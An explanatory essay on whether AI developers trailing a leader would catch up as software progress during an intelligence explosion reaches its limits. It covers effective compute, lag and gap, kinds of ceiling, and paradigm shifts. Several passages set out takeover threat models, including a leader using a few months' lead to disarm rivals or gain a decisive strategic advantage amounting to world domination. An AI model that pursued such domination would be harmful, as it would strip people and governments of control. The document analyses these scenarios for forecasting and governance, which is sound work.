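# Whether AI followers catch up with the leader as software progress nears its limits

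## What are AI leaders competing over, and what limits software?

Among the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the leader is usually only some months ahead of the followers. Many researchers expect AI systems to take over AI research itself, and progress might then become so fast that a lead of months becomes an enormous difference in capability. But much of that progress would have to come from better software on the same machines, and software cannot improve forever. A leader that gets near the limit has to slow down, and followers that are still making the same improvements may then catch up.

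Researchers disagree about how far software is from its limit, how quickly it would improve on the way there, and whether a leader could use its head start to stop anyone from ever catching up.

### Compute and software

AI developers can make better systems in two ways. The first is to use more computing power ("compute"), either by spending more on chips or by waiting for hardware researchers to design better ones. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2. Yet GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent.

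The other way is better software, which here means anything that improves AI without adding computing power. This includes the structure of the model, the algorithm that trains it, the quality of the data, the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs around a model that lets it use a web browser or work through a job in steps.

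Anson Ho gives an example of software progress in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 had years earlier, but it does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. Since the computation was about the same, the difference is software.

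Researchers combine both sources of progress in one measure, *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Software becomes ten times as efficient when it needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same capability. A developer that gets ten times the chips and makes its software ten times as efficient has 10 × 10 = 100 times the effective compute. Because these multiples quickly become unwieldy, people count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. This developer has gained two OOMs, one from chips and one from software.

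Nobody knows precisely how fast the software part grows. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They had only three families of models for working out how much compute alone contributes, and depending on the family, the estimate ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. In a later estimate for Epoch AI that also tries to count the training after a model's first, main run, Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

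Davidson and Houlden assume slower growth in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They take total effective compute to have grown about tenfold a year, with chips and software each contributing half of the growth in OOMs, or a little over threefold. This simplifies the arithmetic, because one OOM then equals one year of recent progress. But if Ho's guess about software is closer to the truth, a recent year was worth more than one OOM, and converting OOMs into years of progress at this rate gives too many years.

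The split is also less reliable than it looks in the formula. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains depend heavily on how much compute a developer uses. Most of the gain it measures comes from one change, the move from an older kind of network called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The benefit of that switch grows with the size of the training run. For small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation), better algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware from a decade of Moore's law. An earlier estimate for ten years of algorithmic progress was 22,000-fold.

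So some measured software progress may really come from buying more chips. This result relies on extrapolating a long way from small experiments, and Ho thinks better data explains much of the measured progress anyway. Still, the result matters for predicting what software could do on a *fixed* stock of chips, because gains that appear only on ever larger machines would stop.

### AI that does AI research

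Human researchers currently produce most software improvements, with growing help from AI. If AI systems did all of this work, the process would become a loop in which better AI provides more and better research labour, that labour produces better software, and better software makes better AI. Eth and Davidson treat this loop separately from hardware because it needs no new chip factories and so could run as fast as the research allows. They call the result a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI software while the hardware stays roughly fixed.

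Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work, and this counteracts the feedback loop. Whether progress speeds up or peters out depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson think the feedback loop is probably stronger, at least at first, because AI software has recently improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

Davidson and Houlden use the term ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for AI that can do all the work of human AI researchers. A company could meet that definition with one slightly better machine per employee or with a million much better ones, so they also specify how many systems there are and how fast they think. With ASARA, a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which gives it 30 × 30 = 900 times the research labour.

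Software progress speeds up by much less than 900 times because ideas need testing, the tests need chips, and in this scenario the stock of chips doesn't grow. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate each other's efforts. In Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model, the thirtyfold speed multiplies the pace of software progress by about 5.5, the thirtyfold headcount by only 2.8, and the two together by about 15. A survey of five AI researchers implied a factor of either 10 or 28, depending on how the interviewers put the question, so these figures are not firm. Davidson and Houlden settle on a deliberately cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

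Even that may overstate how much adding researchers helps. In a July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing research among millions of virtual researchers, coordinating them and combining their results could itself limit the pace of progress, and that models of the intelligence explosion leave this out.

A weak form of the loop may already be operating. On the same page, Epoch AI reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This suggests that AI is helping people write code, which is still far short of AI choosing the experiments.

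### Why software must have a limit

No program will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. The calculator can carry out only so many operations a second and store only so many digits, and expert thinking needs more than that. A warehouse full of the best chips also limits what software can achieve, but that limit is much higher.

A simple calculation also shows that software efficiency can't improve indefinitely. Davidson and Houlden assume, for illustration, that training the first ASARA takes 10²⁸ FLOP. If software could become ten times as efficient 28 times over, a developer could train the same system with a single arithmetic operation, which is absurd, so the improvements have to end well before that. Davidson and Houlden guess that there is room for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement, but this is among the least certain numbers in the debate.

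The literature often calls this ceiling a "physical limit", which can be misleading. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) distinguishes three ceilings. The software limit is the best performance anyone could get from given hardware. The chip technology limit is more literally physical, because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. By the paper's calculation, this leaves about 6.5 orders of magnitude between the efficiency of present chips and that of the best possible conventional chips. The chip production limit is the energy people can capture to run the chips, first on Earth and eventually from the sun's whole output.

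People who argue that followers will catch up once the leader "hits the limits" mean the software ceiling. A developer could reach that ceiling with chips that are nowhere near Landauer's limit, and could then still pull ahead by getting more or better chips. Forethought notes that progress could also slow long before any ceiling, because returns diminish or governments intervene.

### Lag and gap

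The leader's advantage can be measured as a lag or a gap, and mixing up the two causes a good deal of confusion. The *lag* is the number of months since the leader had the follower's current capability. The *gap* is the difference in their capabilities at a given moment, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute or in points on an index.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best models of late 2025 lay within about 0.2 units of one another. The frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. At that rate, a gap of 0.2 units is a lag of about 0.36 years, so the last of the ten was a little over four months behind the first.

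The gap also depends on what one measures. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which was built with the same method, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. The software engineering scores may matter more to anyone who thinks the race depends on automating research.

What ties lag and gap together is the leader's speed, and a software intelligence explosion would change precisely that. Take a follower who is six months behind on the same path:

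| Leader's pace over those six months | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM a year (the recent rate, on Davidson and Houlden's assumption) | 6 months | 0.5 OOM, about 3 times |
| 3 OOMs a year | 6 months | 1.5 OOMs, about 30 times |
| 10 OOMs a year | 6 months | 5 OOMs, or 100,000 times |

The followers in the top and bottom rows are equally far behind in calendar time, but the one in the bottom row is much further behind in capability. The faster rows are plausible. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress will be compressed into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years will be.

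A gap in OOMs can also be converted into time. At the old pace of one OOM a year, a follower takes six months to cover half an OOM. Once its own research reaches ten OOMs a year, it takes about 18 days.

### What a lead could win

In ordinary times, a four-month lead wins a company some customers and prestige, but people who worry about AI races think powerful AI can bring lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for this view. He wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". His reason, also given in the table, is that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

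The standard term for the prize is a *decisive strategic advantage*, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means having enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more concretely as having an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make.

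A decisive strategic advantage is very hard to achieve. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, and that the requirements change over time. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that, against a nuclear power, the leader's AI would have to undermine the rival's ability to threaten retaliation. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state might not gain a decisive military advantage.

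Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a broader case for doubt in a guest passage in *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to Bostrom's chapter. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. But AI budgets have grown since then. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data alone, according to Ho, and by Christiano's arithmetic a developer with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump.

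Bostrom argues that followers may not catch up in time. As Grace summarises him, leading projects in the past have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If progress accelerates, a second project can begin its own takeoff before the first has finished and still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence. The follower might need only a few more months to get there, but the leader could disarm it during that time.

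A ceiling on software may well shrink the gap between leader and follower in the end, but the leader needs its advantage only long enough to achieve something that rivals can't undo by catching up later. That could be outright domination or a lesser position from which rivals can no longer dislodge it. The key question is whether the leader gets there before the follower catches up.

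## Why would a ceiling let followers catch up?

A follower can catch up just by continuing to improve its software after the leader has run out of improvements to make. It doesn't have to copy anything or work faster than the leader did.

### Pace times lag

Suppose the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed lag of τ months (τ is the Greek letter tau). Write L(t) for the leader's level at month t, in OOMs of effective compute. The follower is now where the leader was τ months ago, at L(t − τ), so

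gap = L(t) − L(t − τ)

The right-hand side is the leader's progress over the last τ months, which equals its average pace over those months times the lag.

The gap can therefore change while the lag stays the same. The follower's pace today is the leader's pace τ months ago, so the gap grows if the leader is progressing faster now than it was then, and shrinks if it is progressing more slowly. Once the leader has made no progress for τ months, the gap is zero.

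In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives a toy model in which the time lag between projects stays fixed. Each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can already use. If every project keeps its discoveries secret, its speed depends only on how far it has got, so the second project goes through each stage exactly as fast as the first did. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that speed up along a motorway ramp three seconds apart. On the motorway they are still three seconds apart, but with much more road between them.

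A follower might do better than this. If it has better chips than the leader had at the same stage, or can read what the leader has published, it gets through each stage faster and the lag shrinks. It might do worse if it has less money or fewer chips.

### An example with a constant pace

In this example, the leader starts at month 0 and gains 1 OOM a month, twelve times the recent rate that Davidson and Houlden assume. The follower starts at month 3 and gains at the same rate. For simplicity, neither makes progress before it starts. The table compares a ceiling of 11 OOMs, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's guess of 6 to 16, with a ceiling of 6. All figures are in OOMs.

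| Month | Leader (ceiling 11) | Follower | Gap | Leader (ceiling 6) | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 11 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With the higher ceiling, the follower trails by 3 OOMs (a factor of 1,000) from month 3 to month 11, when the leader reaches the ceiling and stops. Without ever speeding up, the follower then narrows the gap to a factor of 100 at month 12 and a factor of 10 at month 13, and catches up at month 14.

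With the ceiling 5 OOMs lower, the gap still reaches a factor of 1,000, but it stays at that size for only three months instead of eight, and the follower draws level at month 9. Only a ceiling below 3 OOMs would make the largest gap smaller, because the leader would then reach the ceiling before the follower had started. In reality, progress would probably slow gradually as improvements became harder to find, so the gap would start to close earlier and take longer to disappear.

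A slower follower also reaches the ceiling, but much later. If it gains only half an OOM a month, it has reached 4 OOMs when the leader stops at 11. It is then 7 OOMs behind, a factor of ten million, and doesn't catch up until month 25.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a formula for followers that also make progress independently. If the leader advances at pace ν, the follower advances at pace a, and the follower copies nothing, the gap changes by ν − a each month. Suppose the leader is 3 OOMs ahead and slows to half an OOM a month, while the follower continues at 1. The gap closes in 3 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 6 months, and the follower then overtakes if both keep those speeds. A leader that slows down by choice, for example under an international agreement, risks being overtaken in this way. If the leader slows because of a shared ceiling, the follower can catch up but can't overtake, because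 the same ceiling stops it too.

### Where the idea comes from

People worked out how acceleration widens a lead before they said much about what happens when the leader slows down. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pictures two cyclists climbing a steep hill, one some distance behind the other. When the first reaches the top and speeds down the far side, the gap between them grows.

He also gives numbers for his scenario, in which the leader disarms a rival partway through the rival's own takeoff. A project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI does most of its own improving, and another three months to reach superintelligence. The rival starts six months after the leader. When the leader finishes, at month 12, the rival is still three months away from the point where its AI does most of its own improving. If the leader left it alone, the rival would finish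 at month 18, still six months behind.

Bostrom qualifies his growth curves by noting that growth would have to slow near the physical limits of information processing. One of those curves reaches infinity after 18 months. If progress followed it, a follower even a day behind would end up infinitely far behind, so talk of catching up makes sense only because there is some limit. But when he discusses what helps followers, he points to imitation, which he describes as a headwind for the leader.

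Paul Christiano doubted that one project could outcompete the rest of the world, and his doubt would apply with or without a ceiling. But in a comment under Katja Grace's reading guide, he agreed that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world.

Kokotajlo came closer to the pace-times-lag argument, though he got it wrong. In 2019 he argued that if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years could do what a 30-year lead could have done then, which he thought was probably enough to take over the world. In effect, he held pace times lag constant, so that a leader moving ten times as fast would need a tenth of the lag. He also thought the leader had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years.

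In his review he withdrew that last step, because he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If most new ideas are public, everyone speeds up together, and the leader needs far more secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. He still defended the claim that a shorter lead in time is enough when progress is faster. By the same reasoning, if progress slows to a tenth of its earlier pace, a leader needs to be ten times as far ahead in time to have the same advantage, and at the ceiling no lead is long enough.

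In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) replies to Bostrom that AI might improve exponentially at first and only logarithmically later. The leader could then "hit a bottleneck" while systems at an earlier stage catch up. Wu doesn't quantify this, and a logarithmic curve has no ceiling. It keeps rising ever more slowly, so the gap would shrink without quite closing. Wu also points out that the gap has to last long enough for the leader to use it. An AI that can break into a rival's system still needs time to take full control, and the rival may find a defence in the meantime.

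Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the clearest version of this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They start from the falling cost of training. Training a program to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more developers reach any given level, which they call the access effect. It also lets every developer get more for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead as long as there is no ceiling, even as their old capabilities spread.

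Near a ceiling, cheaper training does little for the leader but still helps the followers, so they catch up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader has hardly anything left to gain.

However, they assume a limit on how well a system can perform, or on how useful better performance is, while training keeps getting cheaper. This debate concerns a slightly different ceiling, a limit on software *efficiency*. If software reaches that limit, training gets cheaper only through better or cheaper chips. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could then have equally good software and still have only a tenth of the effective compute.

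Existing AI models offer weak evidence that followers gain ground. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' new language models with the ones they replaced, one capability at a time. If the old model was one unit weaker than usual for that developer in some capability, the new one was only about 0.36 units weaker on average. Having a stronger rival made no detectable difference to this pattern. Diminishing returns would explain why developers improve most where they are weak, but the data can't show that they are the cause. Noise in the scores could produce a similar result, because a model that scored badly by chance will probably be followed by one with a more ordinary score.

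### What has to be true

The argument has four premises, and a leader could keep its advantage if any one of them failed.

The follower must still be running when the leader reaches the ceiling. In the example with the higher ceiling, it spends eight months a thousandfold behind before that point and must then survive another three. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, too, the follower overtakes only if both programmes continue. A leader might be able to stop the follower without using force. Kokotajlo notes that big companies with a technical lead often lobby for regulations that make it harder for others to enter the market. But Wu argues that developing a way to resist a dominant power usually takes less time than becoming one, and that a leader may not even know about rivals that work in secret.

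The follower also needs enough compute to repeat the leader's path, which has become harder to get as training budgets have grown. Pilz and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, released three years later. The largest developers and their partners also design their own chips, which probably cost them less than outsiders pay to use them. A follower short of compute may fall further behind during the fast period, like the half-speed follower above. With a ceiling, it would still have time to find the same software, but it would need more chips to get the same use out of it.

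Another assumption is that only the level a developer reaches matters, not who gets there first. This is reasonable for reading handwritten digits, where nobody now cares which program first passed 99% accuracy, but less so in a market where customers find it hard to switch. Pilz and colleagues point out that Google was building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, so people might stay with it even if a competitor's chatbot became just as good. An early leader could also use its profits to grow until its costs were lower than anyone else's.

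RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled two economies competing over artificial general intelligence, with separate gaps in the quality of their technology, how intensively they use it and how much hardware they have. If these gaps reinforce one another, a temporary lead in technology can lastingly limit the rival's ability to compete. An economy that matched the leader's software would then close only the gap in quality, and might still be behind.

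Finally, both developers must face the same ceiling. Pilz and colleagues cite a simplified experiment in which a model stopped improving because it had learned everything its fixed training data and design allowed. Most AI applications seem far from that point. But such a limit depends on the method and data, so a developer that used others could have a higher or lower one. If the follower's ceiling in the first example were 9 OOMs instead of 11, the follower would stop at month 12 and remain a hundredfold behind. If its ceiling were 13, it would pass the leader after month 14, and the leader would have to find out what the follower was doing differently.

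## What kinds of limit are there, and would every developer meet the same one?

Leader and follower would stop at the same level if the limit were a law of mathematics, but a flaw in one company's model would stop only that company. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, lists six kinds of ceiling at which self-improving AI might level off. Ord thinks this might happen well below the limits of intelligence itself, though he notes that people often assume only those limits would end the process. He leaves open whether every intelligence explosion would end at the same level.

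### Six kinds of ceiling

The highest limit is on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would struggle to predict chaotic systems, and could lose a game that heavily favored its opponent. Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives checkers as a small example. Researchers have worked out how to play it perfectly, so no program will ever play better than that. Every developer would face this kind of limit.

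Yampolskiy also makes the most direct case that every developer would end up in the same place. If intelligence has an upper limit, he argues, self-improving systems will reach it by different routes. Each will then try to run faster by shortening its own code, until they all find the shortest program with the maximum ability. He allows three exceptions: intelligence may have no upper limit, several equally short programs may reach the maximum, or the systems may be specialists in different environments. The first and third could leave a gap between developers, but the second would not, because the owners of those programs would be equally capable. The argument is a thought experiment about a very distant point, since Yampolskiy thinks current systems are probably nowhere near the upper limits.

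A lower ceiling is the most intelligence anyone can get from a given amount of matter and energy. Ord's example is a superintelligence with the best possible software and hardware but only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars to power it. One with the whole galaxy might be more intelligent. Similarly, the leader and a follower would face the same limit on efficiency but might have different numbers of chips.

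Hardware also has paradigms, and the best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows. Developers who buy similar chips share this limit until one of them gets something better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions analog computing and brain-like "neuromorphic" chips as possibilities. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), AI could keep progressing after software plateaus, by improving chip technology and then chip production. This progress would start more gradually, and production has the longest delays because it needs new factories. So a leader that had run out of software improvements might pull away again, but followers would probably have time to catch up on software first.

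The algorithmic paradigm sets another limit, because the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best program that could run on the same chips. Genewein and colleagues describe today's paradigm as training large Transformers on huge amounts of human-made data and then fine-tuning them. While the leader and follower both use this paradigm, they face much the same limit.

Developers may also run out of training data. Existing data leaves out much of what people know but can't put into words, and much of the context they work in. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate applying for an entry-level job. He wouldn't make it the head of Apple, because it would lack experience of the company's culture and nobody there would trust it yet. Gaining the missing experience might take from six months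 to 20 years, depending on the job. Copies of the AI can pool what they learn, but none can learn from events that haven't happened yet.

Every developer faces the same limit on public text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the high-quality supply will run out later this decade. Workplace experience is less evenly shared, because the leader can put its AI to work first and keep what the AI learns private. But if experience builds up only as fast as events happen, a three-month head start gives the leader about three more months of experience, even if it started with a thousand times as much effective compute as its followers. A leader with many more customers would gather more experience in those months.

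Finally, the process may stall early because of the AI it started from. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, limit how much it can improve by rewriting only its own scaffold, and that adding more copies with different tools or instructions doesn't remove this limit. The proof assumes that fixed weights have a best achievable performance, but experience with current models also suggests a limit. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), models that repeatedly refine their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds.

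There is little reason to expect two developers that stall early to stall at the same level of capability, because they start from different models. Yampolskiy describes other ways a single line of systems could stop improving. Bugs that are harmless at first may build up over generations until the software fails, or a system may become too complex to understand itself. Either problem could affect one developer's systems and not its rival's.

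### Who finds the next paradigm?

Developers are most likely to meet the same limit when they all use the same algorithmic paradigm. If the leader stalls at that limit, the followers catch up, but someone may then find a way past it.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how a paradigm runs out. He compares two quantities. The first, g, is how strongly a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, after any losses along the way. The second, σ, is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. Their ratio is

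R = g/σ

The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Burtsev sets σ = β/(X − x), where x is current capability, X is the paradigm's limit, and β controls how sharply research gets harder. As x approaches X, σ grows without bound and R falls to zero.

With Burtsev's illustrative values of β = 2 and X = 1, and an assumed g of 6, R is 3 at the start, when x is 0. It falls to 1 when capability is two-thirds of the way to the limit, and to 0.15 at 95% of the way. Progress continues in the last third, but it no longer feeds on itself.

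Suppose the leader and follower are both at 0.95, and one of them finds a paradigm with a limit of 2. Its R jumps from 0.15 to about 3.2, while the other's stays the same. In this model, its research would also go about 110 times as fast even without the feedback loop, because much more is left to find. Nobody has measured these quantities, and Burtsev presents his own scenarios as demonstrations rather than forecasts. But in the model, two developers that had become equal could quickly move far apart again.

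The change from LSTMs to Transformers, which helped most in large training runs, may have been a milder case. A developer that had stayed with LSTMs would have fallen further behind each time its rivals scaled up.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish paradigm shifts from "evolutions" of the current paradigm. Evolutions include models that keep learning after training, or that can work with almost unlimited text at once. A large research community is already working on these, so a follower has a good chance of getting them too. Paradigm shifts are more dramatic, such as completely new architectures or training procedures. Genewein and colleagues expect these shifts to come in response to a ceiling, and think they are close to impossible to predict.

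The leader reaches the ceiling first, so it can start looking for the next paradigm first. This head start helps less the longer the search takes. Suppose the leader reaches the ceiling three months before its only follower, and once there, each has the same chance per month of finding the next paradigm. If the search takes a developer three months on average, the leader has about an 82% chance of finding it first. If it takes two years on average, the leader's chance is about 56%. With nine followers, each three months behind, and the same two-year average, the leader's chance falls to about 21%.

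A leader with more chips could run more AI researchers and improve these odds. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that extra copies wouldn't help, because new insights have to come one after another, but that faster thinking would. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a human could do a year of this work in under four days. The claim about copies is probably too strong. A hundred researchers trying different ideas are more likely than one to find the right idea, even if none of them thinks any faster. Still, if the argument is partly right, a lead in chips helps less with finding a new paradigm than with exploiting it.

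Ord told Wiblin he doesn't know whether advanced AI mainly requires rare creative ideas or "hill climbing", which means making small changes and keeping the ones that work. His examples of rare ideas include connectionism, building intelligence from networks of simple units. Current models may manage the hill climbing but haven't shown that they can produce ideas like connectionism. If that remains true, the next paradigm may come from a human, who could be working for a follower. That follower would take the lead, and much of what the old leader had learned about improving the old paradigm might be useless.

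### A limit on speed

Ord's other kind of limit concerns how fast AI can improve. A common model of self-improvement uses the equation

dA/dt = kAᵖ

where A is some measure of capability, dA/dt is how fast it is growing, and k and p are constants. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity on a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. They use the equation because it might fit a large part of the rise before something stops it.

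He objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, when in practice developers have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each round takes the *generation time*. A finite number of rounds, each adding a finite improvement, can't produce infinite improvement, so a singularity requires the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, would shorten quickly enough because their total never exceeds two years, but the total for rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, grows without limit.

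Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Improving a scaffold can take seconds, improving pretraining (a model's first, main training run) takes months, and replacing EUV lithography, which prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. AI might make each of these much faster, but each probably needs some minimum time. Scaffolds are quick to change, but they are only a small part of what makes AI better.

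Ord illustrates runaway growth with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which digital researchers work on speeding up the computers they run on. The first doubling of speed takes 24 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the speed becomes infinite by month 48. The table assumes instead that no doubling can take less than a month. It shows the speeds of a leader and a follower three months behind, as multiples of each one's starting speed.

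| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 45 | 16 | 8 | 2 times |
| 46.5 | 32 | 8 | 4 times |
| 47.5 | 64 | 8 | 8 times |
| 48.5 | 128 | 16 | 8 times |
| 58.5 | 131,072 | 16,384 | 8 times |

With the one-month minimum, both developers end up doubling every month, and the leader's advantage settles at a factor of eight. Without it, the leader would become infinitely fast at month 48, when the follower would be at only 16 times its starting speed.

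The minimum produces exponential growth only because each round multiplies speed by the same amount. If that multiple rose with each round, growth would still be faster than exponential and the leader would keep pulling away. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would be linear. Ord finds a constant multiple plausible. Burtsev's model also has a speed limit that more research can't raise. For example, when R is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, the effects of an improvement can double at most once every six months.

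Ord combines the limits on speed and level into four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth, as they do now.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

If the follower goes through the same phases as the leader after a fixed lag, the ratio between leader and follower is steady at first. It rises as the leader's growth rate rises, then is steady again once both are growing at machine speed. It falls to one when both have levelled off, provided they reach the same level. Ord mentions only the rise, which he thinks would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

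The phases may not be this distinct. If developers run out of improvements before the rounds reach their minimum length, they skip the period of steady growth at machine speed. Ord also notes that the standard economic models never produce a plateau. In these models, improvements get harder and harder to find, but diminishing returns of that kind can't stop progress completely.

Ord argues that returns measured over a limited period, such as the early phases of progress, can't show whether growth will run away unless we make strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. He suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. A follower that saw the leader's generation time falling would have some warning that the gap was about to widen.

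### When the test has a ceiling

A plateau on a graph may reflect a limit of the test rather than of the AI. Suppose one system fails one task in a thousand and another fails one in ten thousand. Their scores, 99.9% and 99.99%, are almost the same, but the second system goes ten times as long between failures. If it stopped making mistakes, its time between failures would become infinite, while its score would rise only to 100%.

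Ord says the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a similar problem. It tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kind of tasks METR uses perfectly, however long they were. It might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems, or the same ones with far less compute. In practice, METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work, and METR says it can't estimate horizons beyond that.

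A leader and a follower could therefore both get a perfect score on a test while one was far more capable. That hardly matters if they are competing to read handwritten digits, but if they are competing to design the next generation of AI, the important difference may be on problems that aren't in the test.

Growth can also look exponential on one measure and linear on another, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) pointed out. Ord's example is chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The choice of measure can determine whether growth is faster than exponential, but it usually doesn't affect whether growth heads for a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

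The weakness of effective compute is that it may leave out some of what matters. Recent progress has relied heavily on training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord isn't sure that even unlimited effective compute would make current methods work on tasks without such a check. Two developers could then reach the same limit on software efficiency and still differ in how well their AI handles a negotiation or judges which research questions are worth asking.

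## How much can AI software still improve?

Nobody has measured how far AI software is from its limit, because nobody knows what the best possible software could do. Davidson and Houlden have made the most detailed guess. They think that when a developer first builds ASARA (AI that can do all the work of human AI researchers), the developer's software will still have room to improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion.

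They first compare the computation it takes to train ASARA with the computation a person's brain does while they grow up and learn a profession. Then they guess how much better a learner could be than the brain.

### What the number means

The estimate is of how much better AI could get with the same amount of computation. Suppose a developer trains ASARA with 10²⁸ FLOP, and software then improves by 11 orders of magnitude, the middle of the estimated range. The developer could then use another 10²⁸ FLOP to train a system as good as one that would have taken 10³⁹ FLOP with the old software.

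It doesn't follow that the developer could train ASARA itself with 11 OOMs less computation. That would be 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single modern AI chip can do within minutes. Davidson and Houlden think the limit on such savings could be much lower.

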